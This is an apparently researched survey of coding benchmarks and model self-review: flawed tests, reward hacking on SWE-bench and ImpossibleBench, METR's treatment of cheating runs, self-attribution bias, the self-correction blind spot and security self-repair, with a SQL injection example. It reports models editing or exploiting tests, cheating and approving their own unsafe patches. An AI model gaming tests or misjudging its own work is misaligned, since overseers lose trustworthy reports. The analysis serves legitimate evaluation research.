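A program that returns `year % 4 == 0` passes both tests but is wrong for 1900, which was not a leap year. Tests could also reject correct code. If the test file imported a helper function called `is_century`, which the request never mentioned, a correct program without that helper would fail.

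A program that returns `year == 2024` also passes both tests, although it ignores the rules for leap years. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a signal without doing what it was meant to measure.

### Bugs that the tests miss

HumanEval originally had an average of 9.6 tests per problem. To extend it, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 30 inputs for each problem, then altered these mechanically to produce many more. They took the expected outputs from reference solutions that they had rewritten and checked. The new version averaged 764 tests per problem. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 to 76.2 per cent, so about one in seven of its programs that passed the old tests was wrong. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the old tests overtook it on the new ones.

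A few well-chosen tests caused most of this effect. A selection averaging 16 tests per problem, picked partly because other models' programs had failed them, lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0 per cent.

Tests from real software projects have the same weakness. For each bug, SWE-bench uses the tests that developers included with the original fix and wrote to check that particular fix. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write tests for code that the original tests did not run. They also had a model write plausible but wrong fixes that passed, then added tests to catch them. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed on SWE-bench Verified, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8 per cent). The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

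One task concerned how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if someone set the password as a number. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention such passwords, and some reviewers might consider the new test unfair. The 19.8 per cent therefore depends partly on how strictly one reads each issue.

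### Correct code that the tests reject

Even a benchmark's reference solutions can be wrong. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in the reference solutions for HumanEval, equal to 11 per cent of its problems. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected the 31st of every month because it lacked a pair of brackets. A test that took its expected answer from that solution could reject a correct program.

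A larger problem is that tests can require details that the request leaves out. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, with at least six people reading each. OpenAI reports that at least 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Of these, 49 had tests that enforced particular implementation details, 26 had tests that checked behaviour the description didn't mention, and seven had tests with other flaws.

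In one of these problems, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code had to start reading type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a valid solution that used another name failed. Another problem's description covered only one of the three bugs that the original change had fixed, but the tests checked all three.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. Models are more likely to fail problems with flawed tests, so this sample is not representative of the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate would be about 16 per cent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent, though it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

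In a March study, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, found much less of this. Project maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether particular failed patches were good. Even when a problem has flawed tests, many of the patches that fail will be wrong. METR's sample was also small and came from only three projects.

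OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more difficult tasks, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice later in 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 as broken (27.4 per cent of the 731), and human engineers classed 249 as broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, including some with overly strict tests and some whose tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose letting incomplete fixes pass as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents.

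The top model's score on SWE-bench Pro had nevertheless reached 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests would explain some of those passes, and a model can sometimes guess a missing detail from the surrounding code.

A model may also pass the tests because it already has the answer. On one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes in its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. To prevent this in its own SWE-bench Verified runs, Epoch AI deletes the later commit history and blocks network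 access.

### Passing without doing the task

Reward hacking is usually hard to tell from an honest mistake that happens to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by making the tests contradict the task description. It either changed one expected answer to a wrong one or added a test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions gave the description priority over the tests, so a program could pass only by violating the description. Models could read and edit the tests and submit several times.

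The table gives the percentage of impossible tasks that GPT-5 passed. The strict prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test.

| Source of tasks | Conflict | Condition | Passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | One wrong expected answer | Strict prompt | 76 |
| SWE-bench | Contradictory tests | Strict prompt | 54 |
| SWE-bench | Contradictory tests | Looser prompt | 66 |
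| SWE-bench | Contradictory tests | Strict prompt and a way to end the run | 9 |
| LiveCodeBench | One wrong expected answer | Strict prompt | 2.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Contradictory tests | Loose prompt | 92 |
| LiveCodeBench | Contradictory tests | Strict prompt | 1 |

Other models behaved similarly on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, where o3 passed 49 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent with the strict prompt. That prompt was less effective for o3 on LiveCodeBench, where o3 still passed 33 per cent of the contradictory tasks. The two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, because models had tools only for the SWE-bench tasks.

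These rates measure how often models exploit tests that honest work cannot pass, so they don't show how often models exploit tests in ordinary work. But the OpenAI audits suggest that honest work sometimes cannot pass real test suites either. Some of the passes may also be misunderstandings. Claude Opus 4.1 justified one as necessary to support an older option name, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misreading.

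Reward hacking can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) published an estimate of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and its estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted runs in which Sol cheated.

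| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

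### Why more attempts can raise only the pass rate

A self-repair loop gives a model several chances to pass the same tests, so a wrong program is more likely to get through any gaps in them. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 problems and can't solve the other 40, but each attempt at those has a 5 per cent chance of producing a wrong program that passes. After one attempt, about 62 programs pass. After ten, the chance of at least one false pass on each unsolved problem is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, so about 76 programs pass, although only 60 are correct.

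If the model can solve a problem some of the time, extra attempts do help, up to a limit. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and *q* the chance that it is wrong and passes. If the model keeps drawing fresh programs until one passes, the accepted program is correct with probability

*p* / (*p* + *q*),

however many attempts it took. With *p* = 0.20 and *q* = 0.05, one in five accepted programs is wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this caps accuracy whatever the computing budget. Once they counted the cost of accepting wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

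Repair can be more likely than resampling to produce wrong code that passes the tests, because a failed test reveals which input to fix. If a new test shows that `is_leap` is wrong for 1900, the model might add a special case for 1900, which would raise the pass rate but leave 2100 wrong.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) documents this pattern in 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. Agents repeatedly revised their code against visible tests of single features. Hidden tests then checked whether those features worked in combination, which the specification also required. In the database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and the hidden ones used both in one query.

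Nearly all agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests. Claude Code's score on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 points lower, depending on the search method. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew.

Zhao and colleagues call this whole gap reward hacking, which is probably too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not prove reward hacking. Some agents clearly exploited the tests, including one whose 2,900-line "compiler" had memorised the test inputs. Others wrote features that worked separately but not together, which could be ordinary unfinished work. Either way, a user who saw only the visible test results would overestimate the program.

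*ImpossibleBench* offers more direct evidence that repeated feedback encourages exploitation. Allowing models several submissions raised their average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, and their average exploitation rate on the contradictory versions from 33 to 38 per cent.

### Hidden tests, clearer requests and permission to stop

Hiding the tests reduced exploitation in *ImpossibleBench* to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored that performance and prevented some of the exploitation.

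A loop can use visible tests for repair and hidden ones for the final judgement. The hidden tests stay useful only if nobody reports their failures back to the model, since each report turns a hidden test into a visible one. Hiding tests also makes overly strict ones more harmful. A model with access to the tests for the diagram tool would at least have the name of the function they require, `get_annotation`.

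Clearer requests reduce that problem and may also reduce reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested agents from three companies and found far more reward hacking on ambiguous problems than on unambiguous ones. It had only nine ambiguous problems and 145 unambiguous ones, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Liu and colleagues clarified 83 HumanEval problems more formally, by adding checks that define which inputs a function must accept.

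Some models cheated much less when they could end the run by asking for human help. The strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* already told models to stop at a flawed test, but the loop kept prompting them for submissions. When Zhong and colleagues added the option to ask for help, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, so it is not a general solution.

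### How far a passing test suite supports oversight

An outside signal helps people oversee a model only to the extent that it covers what they want and the model cannot satisfy it by other means. Tests often miss some of what people want, even when the code works. In METR's March study, four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified issues. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, which it measured by having them review human patches that the projects had already accepted. Some rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, while others only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. The models had no chance to respond to the reviews, so many of these faults may have been fixable. Tests also often omit security requirements.

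It is also difficult to detect when a model has passed the tests without solving the task. Two Claude models that read the transcripts from *ImpossibleBench* caught 86 to 89 per cent of the exploits on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was overt enough to detect. If a later model appears to cheat much less, it may be more honest or better at avoiding detection. METR says that ruling out the latter would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

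## Whether models judge their own code more leniently

Where tests leave gaps, developers often ask a model whether its own code is correct or safe. The verdict is useful only if authorship doesn't distort it, which also matters for security repair and for companies that use one model as both author and reviewer. Research on such distortions covers three separate effects:

- Self-preference: when choosing among several programs, a model picks its own more often than their quality justifies.
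- The self-correction blind spot: a model fails to correct an error in its own output that it would correct in someone else's.
- Self-attribution bias: a model rates the same action as better or safer when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. A model may pick its own program because that program is better, whereas a test for self-attribution bias keeps the program the same and changes only how the conversation presents it.

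### Choosing between two programs

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested four pairs of models for self-preference. Both models in a pair, and a third from outside it, judged which of two MBPP solutions was better without being told which model had written each. The only clear case of self-preference was Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2 per cent of the time. DeepSeek chose Haiku's solution 64.2 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the outside judge, did so 63.4 per cent of the time.

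Much of this preference was for documented code. Haiku nearly always documents its programs, and it also favoured documented programs when judging code from two other models. The preference disappeared once the researchers stripped out comments and type annotations and standardised the variable names.

The models also barely recognised their own code. When asked whether they had written a given program, they scored between 49 and 58 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50. GPT-5 answered no for all 1,668 programs it saw. However, GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the judges, and the programs were short.

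Other evidence is mixed. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judge models that is not specific to code, found that most judges favoured answers from their own model or model family more than human ratings justified. In one setting of *CodeAlignBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 scored its own JavaScript 8.6 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while GPT-5 scored it 1.3 points above. For Java in the same setting, Sonnet scored its own code slightly below Gemini's, but GPT-5 scored Sonnet's higher.

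### The same patch in different parts of a conversation

The main evidence for self-attribution bias comes from Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, who tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They compared three ways of asking for a rating from 0 to 10:

- Baseline: a user's message in a new conversation contains the patch and asks for a rating.
- Same turn: the model writes the patch and rates it in one reply.
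- Previous turn: the patch appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

The researchers also varied who had actually written the patch. This matters because an experimenter can insert another model's patch into a conversation and present it as the judging model's own.

To study code correctness, Khullar and colleagues had the models write patches for SWE-bench issues and used the benchmark's tests to determine which were correct. They measured the ratings by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

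The area under the ROC curve was 0.99 in a new conversation (the baseline), 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in the previous turn. A judge in the same turn would therefore misorder about 11 in 100 pairs of good and bad patches, compared with 1 in 100 in the baseline. These figures come from a comparison involving GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and are not averages over the ten models.

The area fell because ratings rose more for bad patches than for good ones. Adding two points to every rating would have kept the patches in the same order and left the area unchanged. A uniform rise would still be harmful in practice, because more bad patches would clear a fixed passing mark.

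Khullar and colleagues also tested how models judge risk. They planted comments in the SWE-bench projects in which supposed maintainers asked for unsafe code, such as insecure shell commands. They kept only the patches that followed these instructions, then asked the models about the security risk and whether to approve the change. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it judged the patch as its own.

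Some of the largest shifts came outside coding. In a simulation where an assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it rated the leak as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect. When the patch stayed in the user's message, average ratings differed by about half a point or less between prompts that named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias appeared when the structure of the conversation implied that the model had written the patch. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias.

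The effect was also strongest when the judging model had written the patch itself. Presenting GPT-5's patches in the conversation as Claude Sonnet 4's own had little effect on Sonnet, which still scored 0.99 on them, so generic wording cannot explain the result. A general inability to see its own mistakes cannot explain it either, since GPT-5 ranked its own patches well in a new conversation.

Khullar and colleagues suggest that models recognise their own work in some way. Barkhordar and Thapa's models failed to identify their own code, which seems to conflict with this, but a model could rate familiar code differently even if it cannot identify the code as its own. Neither experiment establishes the mechanism.

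### Why fixed examples make self-review look better

Developers usually test a reviewing model on a fixed set of good and bad patches, so that every candidate model reviews the same code. Other models or people wrote those patches, so the test largely removes the condition that produces the bias, which is a model reviewing its own code. In the comparison above, such a test would have given an area of 0.99 for a format that scored 0.89 or 0.92 on the model's own patches.

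The developer may also use the fixed set to choose the passing mark. Suppose that the model approves 2 per cent of the bad patches in that set. If self-attribution made approval five times as likely, as in the most affected setting, the model would approve 10 per cent of its own bad patches. In a more realistic test, the model would write the patches and judge them in the format that the finished product will use, and the developer would compare its verdicts with the results of tests that the model cannot see.

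Fixed examples, which the judging models did not produce, can occasionally exaggerate this leniency or even reverse it. Khullar and colleagues found sizeable shifts on 200 fixed computer-use scenarios. But when ten models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, seven were on average harsher on an essay presented as their own.

Researchers who study AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm, worry that copies of a model might deliberately cover for each other. The models that Khullar and colleagues tested are very unlikely to have been doing so, but the reviewer still passed bad work by the same model. They conclude that such failures can occur without deliberate scheming and so aren't decisive evidence of it. Their experiments were short, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

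### Errors that models leave in their own answers

The self-correction blind spot concerns whether a model corrects a mistake without a request to review its work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own reply. For example, after the question "What is 1 + 1?", the words "The answer is 3" could appear in either place. The model then continued, and Tsui checked whether it reached the right answer. The blind spot is

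1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model that recovers from 80 per cent of users' errors and 20 per cent of its own has a blind spot of 75 per cent, the relative drop in its recovery rate. Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the mean blind spot was 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 per cent, to roughly 7 per cent. The table gives the average percentage of correct final answers.

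| Task | Error in the model's reply | The same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9 | 95.7 | 91.0 |
| School mathematics, planted errors | 18.3 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| Harder mathematics, errors from real model answers | 20.0 | 50.4 | 62.0 |

The models therefore often had the knowledge to fix the error but did not attempt a correction. Tsui traces this to training data. The typical answer in five common chat training sets contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", while the typical answer in two large training sets for reasoning models contains 30 or more. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent, and reasoning models showed little or no blind spot.

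Changing the model's internal activations also helped. Tsui measured the average difference between activations when the error was in the model's reply and when it was in the user's message, then shifted the activations towards the user-message case. This raised Llama's accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 1.9 to as much as 31.4 per cent, while a random shift of the same size barely changed it. "Wait" seems to work differently, because it hardly moved the activations in that direction.

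These results are only indirectly relevant to code repair. The tasks involved mathematics and logic, and a repair loop explicitly asks for a review, which may have much of the effect that "Wait" had. The design also cannot separate the effect of authorship from that of position, since a model that has just written "The answer is 3" has reached a natural place to stop. Every example contained an error, so the gain from "Wait" does not show how often the word would lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

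### A proposed mathematical explanation

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offered a theory of why the blind spot occurs. As a model writes, each step updates its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far. A matrix *J*ₜ describes how a small change in the state before step *t* affects the state after it. Multiplying these matrices over *T* steps gives

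F = J_T · … · J₂ · J₁,

which describes how an early disturbance affects the final state. The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of F. If the process repeats, a disturbance fades when ρ is below 1 and can grow when it is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the model's error then persists and makes the wrong continuation look right.

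They also claim that a word such as "Wait" restores correction when its relative effect on the hidden state, κ, satisfies

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The argument treats a user's error as text and a model's error as a disturbance in the hidden state, but in Tsui's benchmark both are inserted text. It therefore does not explain why moving the same words between the user and the model changes the outcome.

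The proof of the threshold derives the opposite inequality, κ < (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), and then asserts the published one. Even the published version gives odd results. The models with a blind spot are those with ρ above 1, and for them the threshold is negative, so any word should restore correction. To explain why "Wait" works, the paper uses ρ = 0.95, a value at which its theory predicts no blind spot.

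The only experimental support comes from Petrova and Vejsiu themselves. For two ordinary language models, they estimate ρ at 1.31 and 1.22, with blind spots of 64.2 and 61.5 per cent. For two reasoning models, they estimate it at 0.81 and 0.74, with blind spots of 9.8 and 7.4 per cent. Many other differences between ordinary and reasoning models would fit this pattern equally well. The paper also gives 64.5 per cent as the average blind spot for these four models without any correction method, although the four figures average about 36. The training-data explanation has better support, because Tsui changed the data and the blind spot shrank.

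### Starting a fresh conversation

The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to move the patch into a new conversation and put it in the user's message. Khullar and colleagues recommend this, and GPT-5 ranked its own patches almost perfectly in this setup, which served as their baseline. It takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the original conversation. Konstantinou and colleagues found that new conversations also helped when models wrote tests for their own faulty programs.

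Direct evidence about fresh reviews is weaker. Song (2026, *Cross-Context Review*) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, ten of them programs, and had the same model review them under four conditions. The study scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

| Review | Errors found (%) | Reports that were right (%) | F1 (%) |
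|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| New session, work and original request | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Same session, one review | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| Same session, second review | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The fresh review clearly beat a second review in the same session, but it did not clearly beat a single review (p = 0.26). In the paper's first version, Song had claimed an advantage over both. Song later excluded one run of the single review because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so it was unclear where they came from. The reviews also differed in language, with Korean used in the original session and English in the new ones. Even in the best condition, the reviews missed more than 70 per cent of the planted errors.

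A fresh reviewer can also lack information that it needs. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) tested this on 47 software designs, each deliberately missing three decisions from an earlier conversation. A reviewer given that conversation as if it had taken part found about one more omission per document than a reviewer without it. Both found similar numbers of the defects visible in the document itself. Khullar and colleagues' advice still allows the reviewer to see the earlier discussion, since a new conversation can include a transcript of the old one as material to examine.

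### Mistakes that author and reviewer share

A fresh conversation changes how the code appears to the model but not what the model knows, so it can misread the task the same way when it reviews the code, just as it can when it writes the tests. Suppose a reviewer misses 90 per cent of faults that come from a misunderstanding it shares with the author, but only 10 per cent of other faults. If shared misunderstandings cause half of the author's faulty programs, the reviewer will miss half of all the faulty programs. An evaluation that uses randomly planted faults might detect only the 10 per cent miss rate.

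Tsui's results on natural errors support this. Tsui showed three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters mistakes from their own past answers, presented as a user's, and they corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. Two of them had corrected 65 and 90 per cent of the planted errors in school mathematics under the same condition. Some of the natural errors came from much harder problems, but excluding two sets of olympiad-level questions raised the correction rates only to between 10 and 13 per cent. These models may have lacked the knowledge to do better.

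GPT-5's area of 0.99 in a new conversation is evidence in the other direction, since those patches contained its own natural mistakes. But that score may overstate how well it reviews code. The patches addressed different issues, so a model could rank them well partly by giving low ratings to any patch for an issue that looked hard, even if it had little ability to tell a good patch from a bad one for the same issue.

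Using a different model as the reviewer avoids self-attribution bias and may bring different knowledge. But models trained on similar data can share misunderstandings, and an ambiguous request can mislead both the model that writes the code and the one that reviews it. Different models can also share weaknesses as judges. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that superficial changes, such as adding a claim to the code that it is correct, could lead models to accept wrong programs they had rejected. Larger models were not reliably more resistant.

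To measure how much a second model helps, an experimenter could collect one model's programs with naturally occurring bugs, add correct programs for the same problems, and have that model and several others review them all in fresh conversations. The main result would be the share of bugs that the original model misses but another model catches at the same false-alarm rate.

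## Models reviewing their own code for security flaws

A model's judgement of its own code matters most where tests miss problems, as they often do with security flaws. Insecure code usually does what the user asked for. The flaw appears only when someone uses the program in a way its author did not foresee, which ordinary tests rarely cover. A self-repair loop that relies on functional tests therefore stops at the first program that passes them, whether or not it is secure.

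### A query that passes its tests

Suppose someone asks for a function that looks up users by name in a database, and the model writes this:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = f"SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

For the name "ann", the query ends in `WHERE name = 'ann'` and returns Ann's row, so a test that looks up Ann passes. But anyone who can type a name can also type `' OR '1'='1`, an attack called SQL injection. The apostrophe closes the name early, and the rest becomes part of the query. The query now matches every row where the name is empty or 1 equals 1, so the function returns every user's email address.

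A model reviewing the function has no failed test to start from. If the prompt asks whether the code does what the user wanted, "yes" is a reasonable answer. To find the flaw, the model has to consider where `name` comes from and what an attacker could put in it. A useful critique would be that the query mixes the user's text with database commands, and that the two should travel separately:

```python
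def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

The database now treats the whole input as a name, and the attack returns nothing.

Other repairs also stop the attack but damage the program. Deleting apostrophes from the input would block it, but the function could then no longer find a user called O'Brien. A function that always returned an empty list would resist every injection. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, therefore count a program *c* as a success only if

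J(c) = F(c) ∧ S(c),

where F(c) means that the program passes every functional test and S(c) that it passes every security test. Many studies of security repair measure only S.

### How many of their own flaws models find

*How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents* (Gong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of security self-review. Four models each completed 121 Python tasks, and each task was prone to a particular flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. About three quarters of the 484 programs contained the flaw. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then checked all the programs, including their own, with a prompt that named the weakness to look for.

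GPT-4 correctly judged whether a program was vulnerable in 74.6 per cent of cases, and GPT-3.5 in 43.6 per cent. Since 76.2 per cent of the programs were vulnerable, answering "vulnerable" every time would have scored slightly higher than GPT-4.

Missed flaws were a larger problem than false alarms in Gong and colleagues' counts, although they blame false alarms. GPT-4 made 123 mistakes but flagged only 15 programs that human reviewers considered safe, so it must have missed at least 108 of the 369 vulnerable programs, or 29 per cent. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5 missed at least 68 per cent.

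*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on the CoV-Eval benchmark. Each model completed 324 programs in C and Python, then judged and repaired its own work. The paper calls self-detection excellent in two small models, InternLM2 7B and Llama 3 8B, because both had a recall of about 92 per cent.

That figure seems to describe safe programs, not vulnerable ones. InternLM2 wrote 235 safe programs and 89 vulnerable ones. The reported 92.34 per cent equals 217 out of 235, and no whole number out of 89 gives it. The other models' figures also fit their counts of safe programs. The results below combine these counts with the reported accuracies.

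| Model | Vulnerable programs, of 324 | Vulnerable programs it flagged (%) | Safe programs it flagged (%) | Vulnerable programs it repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81 | 81 | 27 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 77 | 37 | 49 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 84 | 61 | 23 | 39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 121 | 61 | 29 | 27 |
| Mistral 7B | 91 | 30 | 12 | 64 |
| InternLM2 7B | 89 | 28 | 8 | 39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85 | 21 | 8 | 26 |

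On this reading, the two models with the highest published recall missed most of their own flaws. GPT-4 Turbo caught four fifths of its flaws, but half of its warnings were false, because it wrote far more safe programs than vulnerable ones.

The labels behind these figures are unreliable. They come from VC-Judge, a version of Llama 3 8B that Mou and colleagues trained to spot vulnerabilities. Its labels matched those of human experts on 74 to 78 per cent of programs, depending on the test set.

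CoV-Eval also tests whether models can detect vulnerabilities in programs written by Codex. GPT-4o's F1 score of 94.62 per cent is not evidence of skill, because 477 of the 531 programs are vulnerable and a model that called every program vulnerable would score 94.64 per cent. None of the 20 models beat that score. The models were much worse at naming the type of flaw, and the best of them, Claude 3 Sonnet, got 48.8 per cent correct.

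### Repairing their own code and other models' code

Gong and colleagues next gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the vulnerable programs, named the weakness in each, and asked for a fix. The table shows the percentage of programs the models repaired in one attempt.

| Repairing model | GPT-3.5's programs | GPT-4's programs | Code Llama's programs | CodeGeeX2's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 36 |
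| GPT-4 | 61 | 55 | 64 | 59 |

Each model was worst at repairing its own code, which Gong and colleagues call a self-repair "blind spot". They suggest that a model repeats the programming patterns it learned in training. But the differences are small. GPT-3.5 repaired 28 of its own 92 programs and 30 of GPT-4's 91. GPT-4 repaired 55 per cent of its own programs and 61 per cent of the rest, a gap that chance could easily produce in samples of this size. The choice of repairing model mattered much more, as GPT-4 repaired far more programs than GPT-3.5 did, even among those GPT-4 had written.

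CoV-Eval's results suggest the same conclusion. Seventeen of the 20 models repaired a smaller share of their own vulnerable programs than of Codex's. GPT-4o repaired 49 per cent of its own and 64 per cent of Codex's. But a model's own vulnerable programs come only from tasks it got wrong, so they probably include more flaws that it doesn't know how to fix. Codex's vulnerable programs also include mistakes that a newer model would not make. Khullar and colleagues' experiments on self-attribution bias avoided this problem by comparing verdicts on the same patch.

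These repair rates also overstate what a model could do alone, because the benchmark's repair prompt names the type of flaw. If finding and fixing were independent, GPT-4o would have repaired about 38 per cent of its vulnerable programs without that help. It would also have tried to fix 37 per cent of its safe ones. Neither study checked whether the repaired programs still worked, so some of the repairs counted as successes may have broken the program.

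### Repairs that remove the flaw but add no defence

*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns*, by Rashidi (2026), looks more closely at how security repairs fail. Seven open-weight models were tested on 21 short programs in four languages, each with one known flaw, and were told to fix the vulnerability. The models did not write the code or have to detect the flaw, so the results measure repair rather than self-review.

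The models succeeded in 77 per cent of 131 repair attempts. In another 16 per cent, about two thirds of the failures, they removed the insecure code but did not add the right defence. For example, a model might delete a call to an outdated function for scrambling passwords and then store the passwords as plain text. A scanner that looks only for the outdated function would report the program as clean.

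Success depended on the type of flaw. The models repaired SQL injection in 27 of 28 attempts, where the fix is a standard replacement like the one in `find_user`. They did much worse when they had to add a check the program lacked. One such flaw is path traversal, in which a program that serves files by name lets a user request `../secrets.txt` and read a file outside the intended folder. The models fixed the Python version of this flaw in 2 of 7 attempts. They failed in all three attempts to repair a program that could redirect visitors to an attacker's site.

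Rashidi scored the repairs by matching text patterns and did not run the programs. A repair counted as successful if the insecure pattern was gone and an expected secure pattern had appeared. An unusual but correct defence would therefore count as a failure, and a standard defence used wrongly would count as a success. This makes the results for path traversal less certain than those for SQL injection, because there are several correct ways to check a file path.

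Models sometimes leave out a defence that they evidently know about. In another part of the study, a model wrote a program that fetches any web address a user supplies. The model noted in a comment that production systems should validate addresses to prevent server-side request forgery, an attack that uses the server to reach systems the attacker can't. The program didn't validate them. Gong and colleagues similarly argue that models write insecure code largely because they focus on the requested function, since the same models can fix many of the flaws when told about them.

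Giving a model a general reminder about security does not reliably help. Liang and colleagues tested such a reminder on nine tasks. It raised the share of programs that were both secure and working from 28.9 to 44.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, but lowered it from 22.2 to 11.1 per cent for Qwen3 32B.

### Security tests as feedback

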